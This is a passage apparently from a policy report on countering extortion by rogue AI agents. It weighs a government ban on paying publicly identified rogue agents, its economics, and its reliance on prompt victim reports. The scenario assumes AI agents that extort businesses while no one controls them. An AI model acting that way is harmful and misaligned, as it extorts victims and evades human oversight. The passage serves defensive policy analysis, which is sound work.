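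Governments could also ban payments only to extortionists that the authorities have publicly identified as rogue agents. Sanctions already forbid payments to some criminal gangs. Such a ban would cover every victim in the countries that adopted it, and companies might obey it more readily than a general one, since few would want to be known for funding a machine that nobody controls. If all countries adopted it and 95 percent of victims complied, a 20 percent payment rate would fall to 1 percent, low enough for even the cheap agent to lose money. But like a norm against paying rogue agents, the ban would work only while investigators could keep identifying the agent. To do that, they would need prompt reports from victims, including the small companies that the British plan leaves out.
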